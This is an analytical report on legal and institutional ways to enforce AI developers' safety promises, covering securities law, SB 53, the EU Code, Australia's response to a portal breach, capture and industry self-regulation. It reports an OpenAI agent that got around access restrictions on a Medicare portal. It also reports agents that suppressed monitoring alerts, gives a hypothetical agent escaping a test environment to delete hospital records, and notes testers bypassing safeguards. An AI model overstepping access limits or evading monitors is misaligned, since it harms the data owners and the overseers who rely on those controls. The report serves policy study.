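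American securities law separately protects investors by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements in connection with the sale of shares. Both the SEC and investors who lost money can sue. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. Those charges were about capabilities, but the same principle would apply to a company that falsely told investors it tested every model before release.

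Warnings like those in Anthropic's leaked prospectus help protect a company from investors' claims, because an investor who has read that the technology could threaten humanity can hardly claim later that the company hid the danger. Securities law therefore encourages companies to disclose risks, but it doesn't require them to reduce those risks, and any damages go to shareholders, not to people a model has harmed.

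### Contracts and negligence

A customer can turn a pledge into a contract term. A government department that buys an AI service could require the developer to test each new version and send it the results. If the developer skipped a test, the department could claim damages or end the contract. US government contractors that knowingly make false claims to get paid also risk triple damages under the False Claims Act, and a whistleblower can start the case. In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle claims that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity requirements. A clause on AI testing could be enforced the same way, but it would bind only companies that sell to the government.

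Developers can also make binding promises to each other. Fladgate reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a contract to stress-test each other's commercial models, with a guarantee that neither would keep the other's data. The contract would cover models already on sale, so it wouldn't replace testing before release. Outsiders probably couldn't enforce it.

A company can be liable for negligence without a contract. The injured party has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused the harm. A government tester's warning can help show the lack of care. Suppose UK AISI tells a developer in May that its agents can leave a test environment through a particular flaw. The developer does nothing, and in July an agent uses the flaw and deletes a hospital's records. The hospital can use the warning to show that the developer knew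 about the flaw, so it doesn't have to argue that the developer should have foreseen the attack. If the developer had fixed the flaw promptly, the same warning would have helped its defence.

No negligence case based on a finding by CAISI or UK AISI appears to have reached a court. The closest known case is Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman over harm to ChatGPT users. Its ten counts include negligence and public nuisance, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that the company ignored repeated warnings from internal and external experts while falsely assuring users that the product was safe.

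One plaintiff in Hawaii has tried to enforce OpenAI's pledges more directly, through the courts. Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* explains the plaintiff's request for a pause until OpenAI takes the safety measures it has itself called necessary. These include restoring a commitment that the plaintiff describes as 20% of the company's resources for safety research, although OpenAI's pledge covered only computing power. Before ordering OpenAI to honour the pledge, a court would have to decide what the company had promised and on what grounds a person in Hawaii could enforce it.

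### Laws on safety frameworks

California's SB 53 solves part of that problem by specifying which document is binding. The California Legislature's *California § 22757.12* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for its most advanced models. The law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Before it took effect in January 2026, a company that ignored its own framework mainly risked criticism, but the state attorney general can now sue it.

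The developer must also publish a report when it releases a model, and it may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* notes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators added this exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million when they amended the bill.

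SB 53 specifies which subjects a framework must cover, but the company chooses how strict to be. As under the Seoul commitments, the company could apparently loosen a threshold to release a model, and it would have 30 days to publish and explain the change. The state can't do much about a weak framework if the company follows it.

Governor Gavin Newsom seems to agree that the law needs strengthening. On 18 September he gave an expert group two months to recommend improvements and ordered work on a "kill switch" for frontier models that escape control, as Fladgate reported.

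New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027, so no one can enforce it yet. Illinois's SB 315 adds an outside audit. An attorney general may never learn that a company skipped a private test, but an auditor with access to the company's records can ask to see the results. The audit will help only if the auditor is independent and someone acts on the report.

### The EU Code and Meta's refusal

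The EU's AI Act imposes duties whether or not a company has made a promise. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack.

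The Code of Practice describes ways to carry out these duties. A company that signs and follows it can use that to show regulators that it complies with the Act. Following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance, and signing it doesn't prevent an investigation.

When Meta refused to sign in July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta still has to meet every duty in the Act and show in some other way that it does. The European Commission has warned companies that haven't signed that they may receive more requests for information. Publishing a model's weights wouldn't exempt Meta either, because the Act relaxes some documentation duties for open-source models but not for those with systemic risk.

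Refusing the Code might therefore create more work for Meta than signing it. Refusing could still make sense if Meta thinks it can satisfy the Act more cheaply, or wants to argue later that the Act requires less than the Code does.

### A skipped test in three places

Suppose a developer has yearly revenue equivalent to €20 billion and has trained a new model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its published framework promises three weeks of testing for biological misuse before each major release. A rival is about to launch, so the developer releases the model without that testing.

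In California, the developer has broken SB 53 by skipping a test that its own framework required, and the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. If the developer also published a report claiming it had done the test, that would be a second violation and could bring the total to $2 million. The attorney general could add a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, as in the OpenAI case. But SB 53 gives him no power to stop a release in advance, and he might not find out about the skipped test unless an employee told him.

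In the EU, the developer must evaluate the model even if it never promised to. If it signed the Code, it can no longer cite the Code as evidence that it complied. If it did not sign, it must show that it evaluated the model adequately in some other way, which will be hard without this test. The Commission can demand information, examine the model itself and, in serious cases, restrict it or have it withdrawn from the market. The maximum fine is 3% of €20 billion, or €600 million, hundreds of times the maximum in California. The Commission would probably impose much less for a first offence.

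Utah has no such law. A bill there would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but it died in the state senate after a White House office called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). If only Utah and federal law applied to the developer, the FTC could still act if the promise had misled consumers, a customer could sue if its contract required the test, and anyone the model harmed could claim negligence. If none of these conditions held, the developer would face no legal consequence.

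The largest developers are based in California or do business there, so SB 53 also gives people in Utah some indirect protection. People in Britain benefit similarly, although UK AISI has no right to demand a model. Fladgate reported that Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 had increased pressure on the British government to give the institute a basis in law. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has also recommended giving it one.

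### Australia and the Medicare portal

In 2024 Australia's government issued voluntary guardrails for AI and promised mandatory ones for high-risk systems. The National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 dropped that promise in favour of existing laws, guidance and a new AI Safety Institute, as Mondaq's *Australia Now Has A National AI Plan. Now What?* explained. The government returned to binding rules within a year of dropping them.

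In June 2026, an OpenAI agent collecting information on Australian public health spending got around access restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system. It opened some non-public files containing general Medicare data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the direct effects minor.

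The slow disclosure did more damage to OpenAI's standing. The company learned of the intrusion in August. It told the government on 10 September, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, a Russian news report, so it waited between ten days and almost six weeks. It sent the notice to a low-level public email address, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met Sam Altman about a week before the notice arrived. Albanese made the incident public on 23 September.

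OpenAI seems to have broken no Australian law, though the federal police had not opened an investigation, on the grounds that nobody had formally reported a crime. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament in October that reporting such incidents was voluntary and that they would welcome a duty to report them, according to the Czech broadcaster ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*.

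Even SB 53 might not have required a report to the authorities in a similar case. According to the Assembly's analysis, legislators narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. That could exclude a case where an agent opens files it shouldn't but hurts no one.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review and announced plans for binding rules. Frontier companies operating in Australia would have to secure their models throughout development and use, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly, publish safety frameworks and adapt to updated standards. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise.

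Ministers had not yet decided the most important details. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman, lists several open questions, including the definition of a frontier company, the meaning of "rapidly", the size of the penalties and the depth of the evaluations. In September an assistant minister expected a bill by the end of the year, but by November ČT24 reported that the government would send it to parliament in 2027.

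Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reported that the review also proposed considering a criminal offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to stop its model from causing harm. A company could then be liable even if no employee had told the agent to break in. The offence might also discourage companies from reporting incidents, especially ones outsiders were unlikely to discover, since a report could become evidence against them. The government has agreed to explore limits on how authorities can use information from such reports.

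### The FRONTIER Act and competing bills

The United States has no federal equivalent of SB 53. The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out duties that increase with a company's size:

| Developer | Duties in the July version |
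|---|---|
| Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large: revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Also write, publish and follow a safety framework; have an audit every year |
| Very large: revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending | Also retain a government-licensed organisation that continually assesses whether safeguards are adequate |

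The bill allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A company that ignored its framework for 60 days could owe $60 million, while the same conduct might cost it $1 million in California. A new official in the Commerce Department would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company couldn't comply by writing a nearly empty one.

The July version would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, with renewal possible only after a new finding. To justify an order, the danger must be of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The Medicare intrusion would have fallen far below this threshold, although developers might have had to report it as a loss of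 control.

In return, companies would get a single set of national rules. The July version of the bill bars states from imposing new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, a clause aimed at laws like SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. On 19 November, Trahan published a revised summary under which more protective state laws would survive, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). That would remove much of what companies stood to gain from the bill. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

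Senators have discussed a broader duty to take reasonable precautions against harm, which would apply regardless of what a company has promised. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary could demand proof of those precautions and send government auditors to test models, and that negotiators were also debating a role for the federal courts in blocking unsafe releases. Someone would have to decide what is "reasonable". Senator Maria Cantwell's alternative would leave that largely to NIST, which would write standards that developers had to meet before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

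Two other proposals are more drastic. The AI Kill Switch Act would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026, *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*). Bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause work on systems above 10²⁵ calculations until a federal review process exists. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison (Landes, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*).

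Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December. Any bill still pending when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, which improves the chances of a strict bill reaching the president. But Trump said in September that existing law was adequate. With 56 Senate seats, Democrats are 11 short of the 67 votes needed to override a veto if every senator votes, so they would need Trump's agreement or considerable Republican support.

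### Whether enforcement discourages promises

If breaking a promise can lead to a lawsuit, a company may prefer to promise less. Some evidence suggests that this happens. Meta signed the unenforceable pledges of 2023 and 2024 but rejected the EU Code, which has legal consequences. Anthropic removed its promise to pause from its framework less than two months after SB 53 began to require companies to follow their frameworks. Anthropic cited its competitors as the reason, and the law may have played no part. Still, SB 53 had made it riskier to leave a promise in the framework that the company no longer intended to honour.

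Enforcement can also discourage openness about failures. OpenAI reported in October that some of its agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and a month later published research on how supervision gets harder as models improve. Bonta used both disclosures in his lawsuit. Another company's lawyers might conclude that it should publish less.

But companies also write weak promises when nobody can enforce them, as they did in the White House Accord and the Paris Call. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all signed the EU Code despite its legal consequences. In September 2026, with SB 53 already in force, Amodei and Altman promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The possibility of enforcement doesn't stop companies from making ambitious promises, though they might have made more without it.

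A smaller promise can also benefit the public more if the company keeps it. Suppose a company voluntarily promises ten safety tests but runs five. Once such promises become enforceable, the company promises only six tests and runs all six, so the public gets one more test than before.

The objection is strongest against laws that punish broken promises without requiring any, since a company can avoid risk by saying nothing. SB 53 is less vulnerable because it requires large developers to publish a framework on specified subjects, but they can still write an undemanding one. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked that the government, rather than companies, set the standards. The EU's duty to evaluate the most powerful models already works this way. A company can't escape that duty by promising less, although regulators still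 have to decide how much evaluation is enough.

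## Whether industry-shaped oversight serves the public or the companies

Regulators will need advice on how much evaluation is enough, and most people who know how to test a frontier model work for a developer or used to. The institutes already rely on companies for access to models, and companies help write the standards. Critics conclude that such oversight will protect the industry better than it protects the public.

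### Self-regulation, independence and capture

*Self-regulation* means that an industry writes rules for its own members and checks whether they follow them. An overseer is *independent* if it can reach and publish a conclusion that others dislike without losing what it needs to do its work. *Capture* happens when an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees.

An industry may police itself strictly if it fears another accident, while a government regulator can end up favoring companies because its officials hope to work for them. Depending on companies doesn't necessarily mean serving them, since a tester that needs a company's permission may still publish findings that embarrass it. Independence from companies also doesn't guarantee that a tester serves the public, because it may still have to please a president.

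The economist George Stigler made the idea of capture famous in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Because capture is easy to allege and hard to refute, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Anyone who alleges capture should explain what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry deliberately caused the shift. A company's support for a rule doesn't prove capture, because companies also support some rules that serve the public.

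### The capture argument

The argument that AI standards will suit the companies has three premises. The first is that government testers depend on companies for access, expertise and staff. The second is that companies help write the standards that testers and auditors will use. The third is that people who depend on companies, or write rules with them, will give the companies what they want. Critics usually leave the third premise unstated, although the first two prove little without it.

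Government testers in Britain and the United States have no statutory power to demand access to AI models. In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, from the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of British MPs, listed ten gaps in Britain's oversight of AI. One was the lack of statutory powers for model access, and another concerned independent verification of safety claims. A tester without such powers has a reason to be lenient. If UK AISI publishes an embarrassing finding about a company's model in September, it could lose the chance to test that company's next model in December.

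Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 shows that companies can act this way, but it doesn't show that they do. The company may have withheld the model to avoid more bad results like those of its previous model, or because Washington reportedly asked it to.

The institutes also recruit from the companies. Geoffrey Irving, who became UK AISI's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI, according to 李's Chinese news report *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. If so, the same person helps govern a developer and advises the body that tests its models. Both men have spent years working on the dangers of AI, which gives an institute good reason to want them. A ban on hiring from developers would make the institutes more independent but much less competent.

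Company money is a smaller factor. OpenAI reportedly gave roughly a fifth of the funding for UK AISI's Alignment Project, which doesn't pay for the institute's tests of OpenAI's models. Donors could still influence which research questions get attention, and if the institute hopes for another donation, it has one more reason to stay on good terms with them.

### What the institutes have published

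Unfavourable findings are the best evidence against the third premise. By December 2025 UK AISI had got past the safeguards of every system it had tested, and its later comparison of GPT-6 Astra with earlier models undercut OpenAI's claim that Astra was better aligned. The institute still went on to test GPT-6.2 Astra. A tester captured by the industry would have had little reason to publish that comparison, and a company determined to punish criticism would have stopped cooperating.

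This evidence is incomplete because outsiders see only the findings that an institute publishes and can't tell how many it drops or softens. The comparison also came out after the launch, when it could do OpenAI less harm. UK AISI may be free to publish findings that embarrass a company but less willing to publish them when they would do the most damage.

We can learn less from CAISI's public record about its independence from American companies. According to NIST's news listings, CAISI evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. That model's weights are public, so CAISI could criticise it without risking access. Bad results for a Chinese rival may also help the American developers that CAISI depends on. A harsh public report on an unreleased American model would be better evidence of independence, but CAISI has published none in 2026.

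### Pressure from the White House

The main reason for that silence appears to be political. Soon after the executive order of June 2026, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration implemented the order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* also reported that the White House had made CAISI take down its announcement of agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

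The pause continued past the summer. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) still described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research. That is slightly too broad, because NIST lists guidance on incidents that CAISI issued in October under its new name. CAISI still publishes advice for developers in general, but the public no longer gets its reports on how particular models perform.

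Control over CAISI's staff has shifted too. Around April, the Commerce Secretary invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to help manage the agency. By October, the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Supporters told the Associated Press that the change could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Moving closer to the president could increase CAISI's influence, but it would also make it harder for the agency to contradict him.

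CAISI has no permanent basis in law, so an administration can rename it, change its purpose or stop its publications without asking legislators. Its small budget also makes it hard to replace staff who leave or to build facilities that don't rely on companies.

The removal of Collin Burns as director of CAISI shows how hard it is to tell whether the government is protecting a tester's independence or interfering with it. A tester needs protection from its director's former employer, but Burns had given up his Anthropic shares, which is the usual remedy for a financial conflict. Hindustan Times reported that some officials believed the request for his resignation stemmed from the administration's feud with Anthropic. If they were right, the White House damaged CAISI's political independence while claiming to protect it from industry influence. Other experts have also seen that they could give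 up a good job and their shares for a post that lasts less than a week.

OpenAI sided with CAISI in these disputes, both in talks with the administration and by asking policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A critic could plausibly answer that companies would defend a friendly tester that has no power over them, especially if the alternative is a security agency that might delay releases. But if support and hostility would both count as evidence of capture, neither is very informative. The case against the companies is incomplete by Carpenter and Moss's test, because officials, not companies, are known to have stopped the reports.

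CAISI's position is more awkward because its work with companies is meant to help with both "harnessing and securing" the potential of commercial systems, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. A body that promotes a technology may hesitate to report its dangers. The United States had this problem with nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission because it both promoted and regulated reactors.

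### Who writes the standards

The second premise of the capture argument is also true. The UK's AI Security Institute plans to develop best practice with developers and expects that it could later inform formal technical standards. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) said that it did not seek to mandate requirements. Early drafters can have a lot of influence because so little exists for them to amend. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies evaluations, told the Associated Press that there was still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world.

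Company involvement doesn't always lead to lenient rules. Independent experts wrote the EU's Code of Practice after taking comments from companies and many others, and Meta rejected it as too demanding. Companies also had a say in the much weaker White House Accord, but its first draft came from Mark Zuckerberg.

The Accord is therefore good evidence that companies write rules they find acceptable, but it isn't an example of capture, since there was no overseer to capture. Capture would become possible if companies persuaded officials to adopt the Accord's wording as the legal standard.

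### Responsible Care

Chemical companies set up a similar programme after gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. In 1988 the main American trade association for chemical manufacturers adopted Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes on pollution, accidents and relations with nearby communities. Members had to take part, but for more than a decade they did not need an outsider to certify that they followed the codes.

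Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They studied about 3,600 facilities belonging to roughly 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996, using the emissions that American law requires plants to report. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of business. They could then test whether a firm was cleaner than similar firms and whether it improved faster after joining.

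King and Lenox studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme. They found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members, and that firms with high emissions for their sector were more likely to join. They argued that, because the programme had no effective sanctions, firms could gain a better reputation without doing the work. Their comparison couldn't rule out that the programme helped the whole industry, for instance if non-members copied its published codes.

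Later work complicates the result. Lenox and Jennifer Nash (2003) compared four trade-association programmes, and their results suggest that dirtier firms are drawn to a programme unless it can credibly threaten to expel them. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) tried to allow for this by comparing otherwise similar plants, and estimated that Responsible Care plants emitted about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than they would have outside the programme. But in a companion study they found about three fewer accidents a year per 100 plants. One likely reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

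The pattern of poor performers joining for cover doesn't fit the AI companies well, since the first two to sign with the US institute have also published the most about their flaws. But reputation and disclosure are poor measures of safety. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members only because the law made both report their emissions. No similar record of AI incidents exists, so nobody can run the same study on the AI forums.

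### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the country belongs to it. Joseph Rees described its methods in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the operators' belief that another accident at any plant could destroy public support for all of them.

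Teams that include experienced staff from other plants inspect and grade each site about every two years. The institute shares the grades with the industry's chief executives at a closed meeting, so the head of a plant with a poor grade has to face colleagues who know about it. A poor grade can also raise the plant's insurance costs. Over the following decades, plants became much more reliable, and unplanned reactor shutdowns fell steeply. The institute was only partly responsible, since the government regulator also became stricter and the expense of an idle reactor gave companies their own reason to avoid shutdowns.

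The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why the regulator mattered, because criticism from industry peers seems to have become much more persuasive once the government had closed the plant. The institute had criticised the plant for years, with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the reactors shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute's president then sent the owner's board a severe assessment of the company's management, and the top executives soon left.

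The institute gave its reports to the regulator on the understanding that they would stay confidential, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the regulator withhold them from a campaign group. Confidentiality probably made plant staff more candid with the institute's inspectors, but it also prevented people who lived near a reactor from seeing its grade. The public could accept this more easily because the regulator had its own inspectors and published its own findings.

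The table compares these programmes with the main AI arrangements. A dagger marks a column not yet confirmed against a primary source.

| | Responsible Care, to 2001† | Nuclear operators' institute† | CAISI and UK AISI testing | White House Accord | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | Members assess themselves | Teams with staff from other plants | Government testers, with the company's consent | An auditor the company chooses | Certified auditors; its own role undecided |
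| Sanctions | Expulsion in theory | Grades, insurance costs, pressure from other chief executives | None known | None | Not set out |
| Regulator behind it | For pollution law, not for the codes | Yes, with power to close a plant | None with power over releases in either country | A task force without statutory powers | None |
| Who takes part | Association members | Every operator | Companies that agree | Six signatories | Three founders; membership undecided |

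The AI arrangements look more like Responsible Care, although government testers are an important improvement on self-assessment. AI companies have little peer inspection. The contract that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating to test each other's models would be a start. According to Fladgate, Elon Musk proposed in September that rival laboratories test one another's models before release. Neither idea includes a closed meeting where a company's peers learn of its failings.

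AI companies would find it harder to copy the nuclear institute. Most utilities in 1979 had local monopolies, so they lost little by showing a visitor from another state how they ran a plant. A visitor from Anthropic could learn things at OpenAI that would help Anthropic win customers. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill saw the same obstacle when it recommended a safety institute for oil companies, which also compete and guard their methods.

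AI developers are exposed to each other's failures to some extent, since OpenAI's accidents led the FTC to investigate its rivals too. The Australian plan that Piper Alderman described would add the regulator that is now missing, with the power to compel access and penalise breaches. A tester working beside that regulator would have less reason to keep companies happy.

### The Frontier Model Forum

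Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its staff develop and publish guidance on subjects such as red-teaming, and members have agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. The Forum can spread a good safeguard quickly, as Anthropic hoped it would with its nuclear classifier.

That October the founders named Chris Meserole the first executive director and created a fund for outside research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* put the fund at more than $10 million, part of it from philanthropists. That is about the same as CAISI's budget for a single year. It is a small contribution for companies of this size, but it can pay for research that no one would otherwise do.

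The Forum doesn't claim to be a regulator, so criticising it for never punishing a member misses its purpose. The danger is that legislators will treat membership as proof that somebody is checking the companies. According to 李, a person who had worked with the Forum made a similar point about the newer Standards Authority, warning that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating another organisation.

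### The planned Standards Authority

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would go further. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working on a standards body with other leading companies, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported the tentative name and said the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

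Reports differ on how advanced the plan was. The Straits Times described the companies as exploring the idea, while The Information's sources said that a working group was already considering candidates for chief executive. Some had not yet been approached, so the group may only have had a list of people it hoped to recruit. No launch had been confirmed by early December, so the Standards Authority is best treated as a plan.

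李 lists four main tasks for the Authority, which would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how companies should carry out voluntary promises they have already made, and certify independent auditors. The third could be the most useful, because a common definition of words like "robust" would make it possible to tell whether companies had kept their promises.

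The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to add to its work. That could help, but a well-funded industry tester might also give politicians an excuse to leave CAISI underfunded. In comments to the Associated Press, Logan Koepke of the civil rights nonprofit Upturn asked what role government testing would play if companies had their own evaluation systems and also hired outsiders.

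The companies took their model from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. Firms that deal in securities with the public generally have to join. FINRA writes rules, examines firms, and can fine or expel them, and an expelled firm loses most of its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

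Without government involvement, the AI version of FINRA would lack what gives FINRA its force. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) noted that the Authority's enforcement powers had not been set out. A company the Authority expelled could keep selling its models unless customers, insurers or governments refused to deal with it. Nobody outside the industry would have to approve the Authority's rules either.

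Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted a body with federal oversight. The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled. According to one account, it stalled because Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. According to another, the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. Both can be true, since officials who already disliked the plan could cite the two executives' opposition. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government did more.

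This history doesn't fit a simple version of the capture argument. Three of the largest developers asked for more government involvement than they got, while Meta and Nvidia opposed it. But the three may also have wanted a regulator they could influence, so their request doesn't prove they were acting in the public interest. Carpenter and Moss would ask what each proposed rule would do for the public, which is hard to judge because the draft order hasn't been released.

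### When safety cooperation could break competition law

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat an agreement to fix prices or limit output as illegal without examining its benefits. They judge most joint research and technical standards by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

Suppose three developers agree on a method for testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and each runs the test and then launches when it likes. This agreement resembles an ordinary technical standard. If they instead agree not to release stronger models before March, customers lose the products that competition would have brought them in January and February. A court could see that as a limit on output, even if the companies sincerely wanted time for safety work.

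Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust charge. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court replied that Congress had chosen competition and that a trade group couldn't overrule it. Joint work on safety can also hide a restraint on competition. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay their introduction. The companies settled without admitting the charge.

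When Dario Amodei called for slower development, he asked for a government waiver for certain safety conversations. He warned that in as little as six months, AI agents might be able to shut down the internet. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the three companies did not need a waiver to talk about safety and had already been working together for several weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

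The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Lehane was probably right about most talks on safety, and several antitrust experts noted that the authorities had already said companies may share information on cybersecurity. A coordinated slowdown is riskier. Some experts thought existing doctrines would allow cooperation to prevent a catastrophe, but the engineers' case gives a company's lawyers reason to doubt that they would. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, a much bigger request than a waiver for conversations.

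Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC, said his personal view was that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption together. The regulation could keep new competitors out, and the exemption would let established companies stop competing. A month earlier he had called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious" and cited their almost weekly releases as evidence that it was healthy. A slowdown would reduce that competition. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that he saw bigger risks in chips, energy and construction.

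Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't answer Amodei's argument. If the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, each will rush unless they can all make a binding agreement to be careful, and the law may forbid that agreement. If it does, the public gets faster releases and more danger. Ferguson's objection is strongest against an exemption that lets companies decide for themselves when to slow down and for how long.

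A promise from the FTC not to sue would give only partial protection, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also bring antitrust cases, and private plaintiffs can win three times their losses. Full immunity would require an act of Congress, and European authorities wouldn't have to respect it.

Government supervision can also help with this problem. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that stock exchanges were immune from an antitrust claim over fixed commissions because Congress had put those commissions under the Securities and Exchange Commission's supervision. An AI standards body under similar supervision would have a better claim to immunity, and officials could reject a slowdown that served only the body's members. An executive order alone probably couldn't provide that immunity, so even the plan that stalled might have left the companies open to antitrust claims.

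### Smaller developers

Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that rules for such an important technology "cannot be written by a small group of commercially aligned companies". He worries that these companies will write rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow, whereas critics of oversight usually fear that companies will write lenient ones. If certification cost $5 million a year, for example, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.025% of it on certification, while a company with $50 million would spend 10%. The larger company might support the requirement even if the requirement did nothing for safety.

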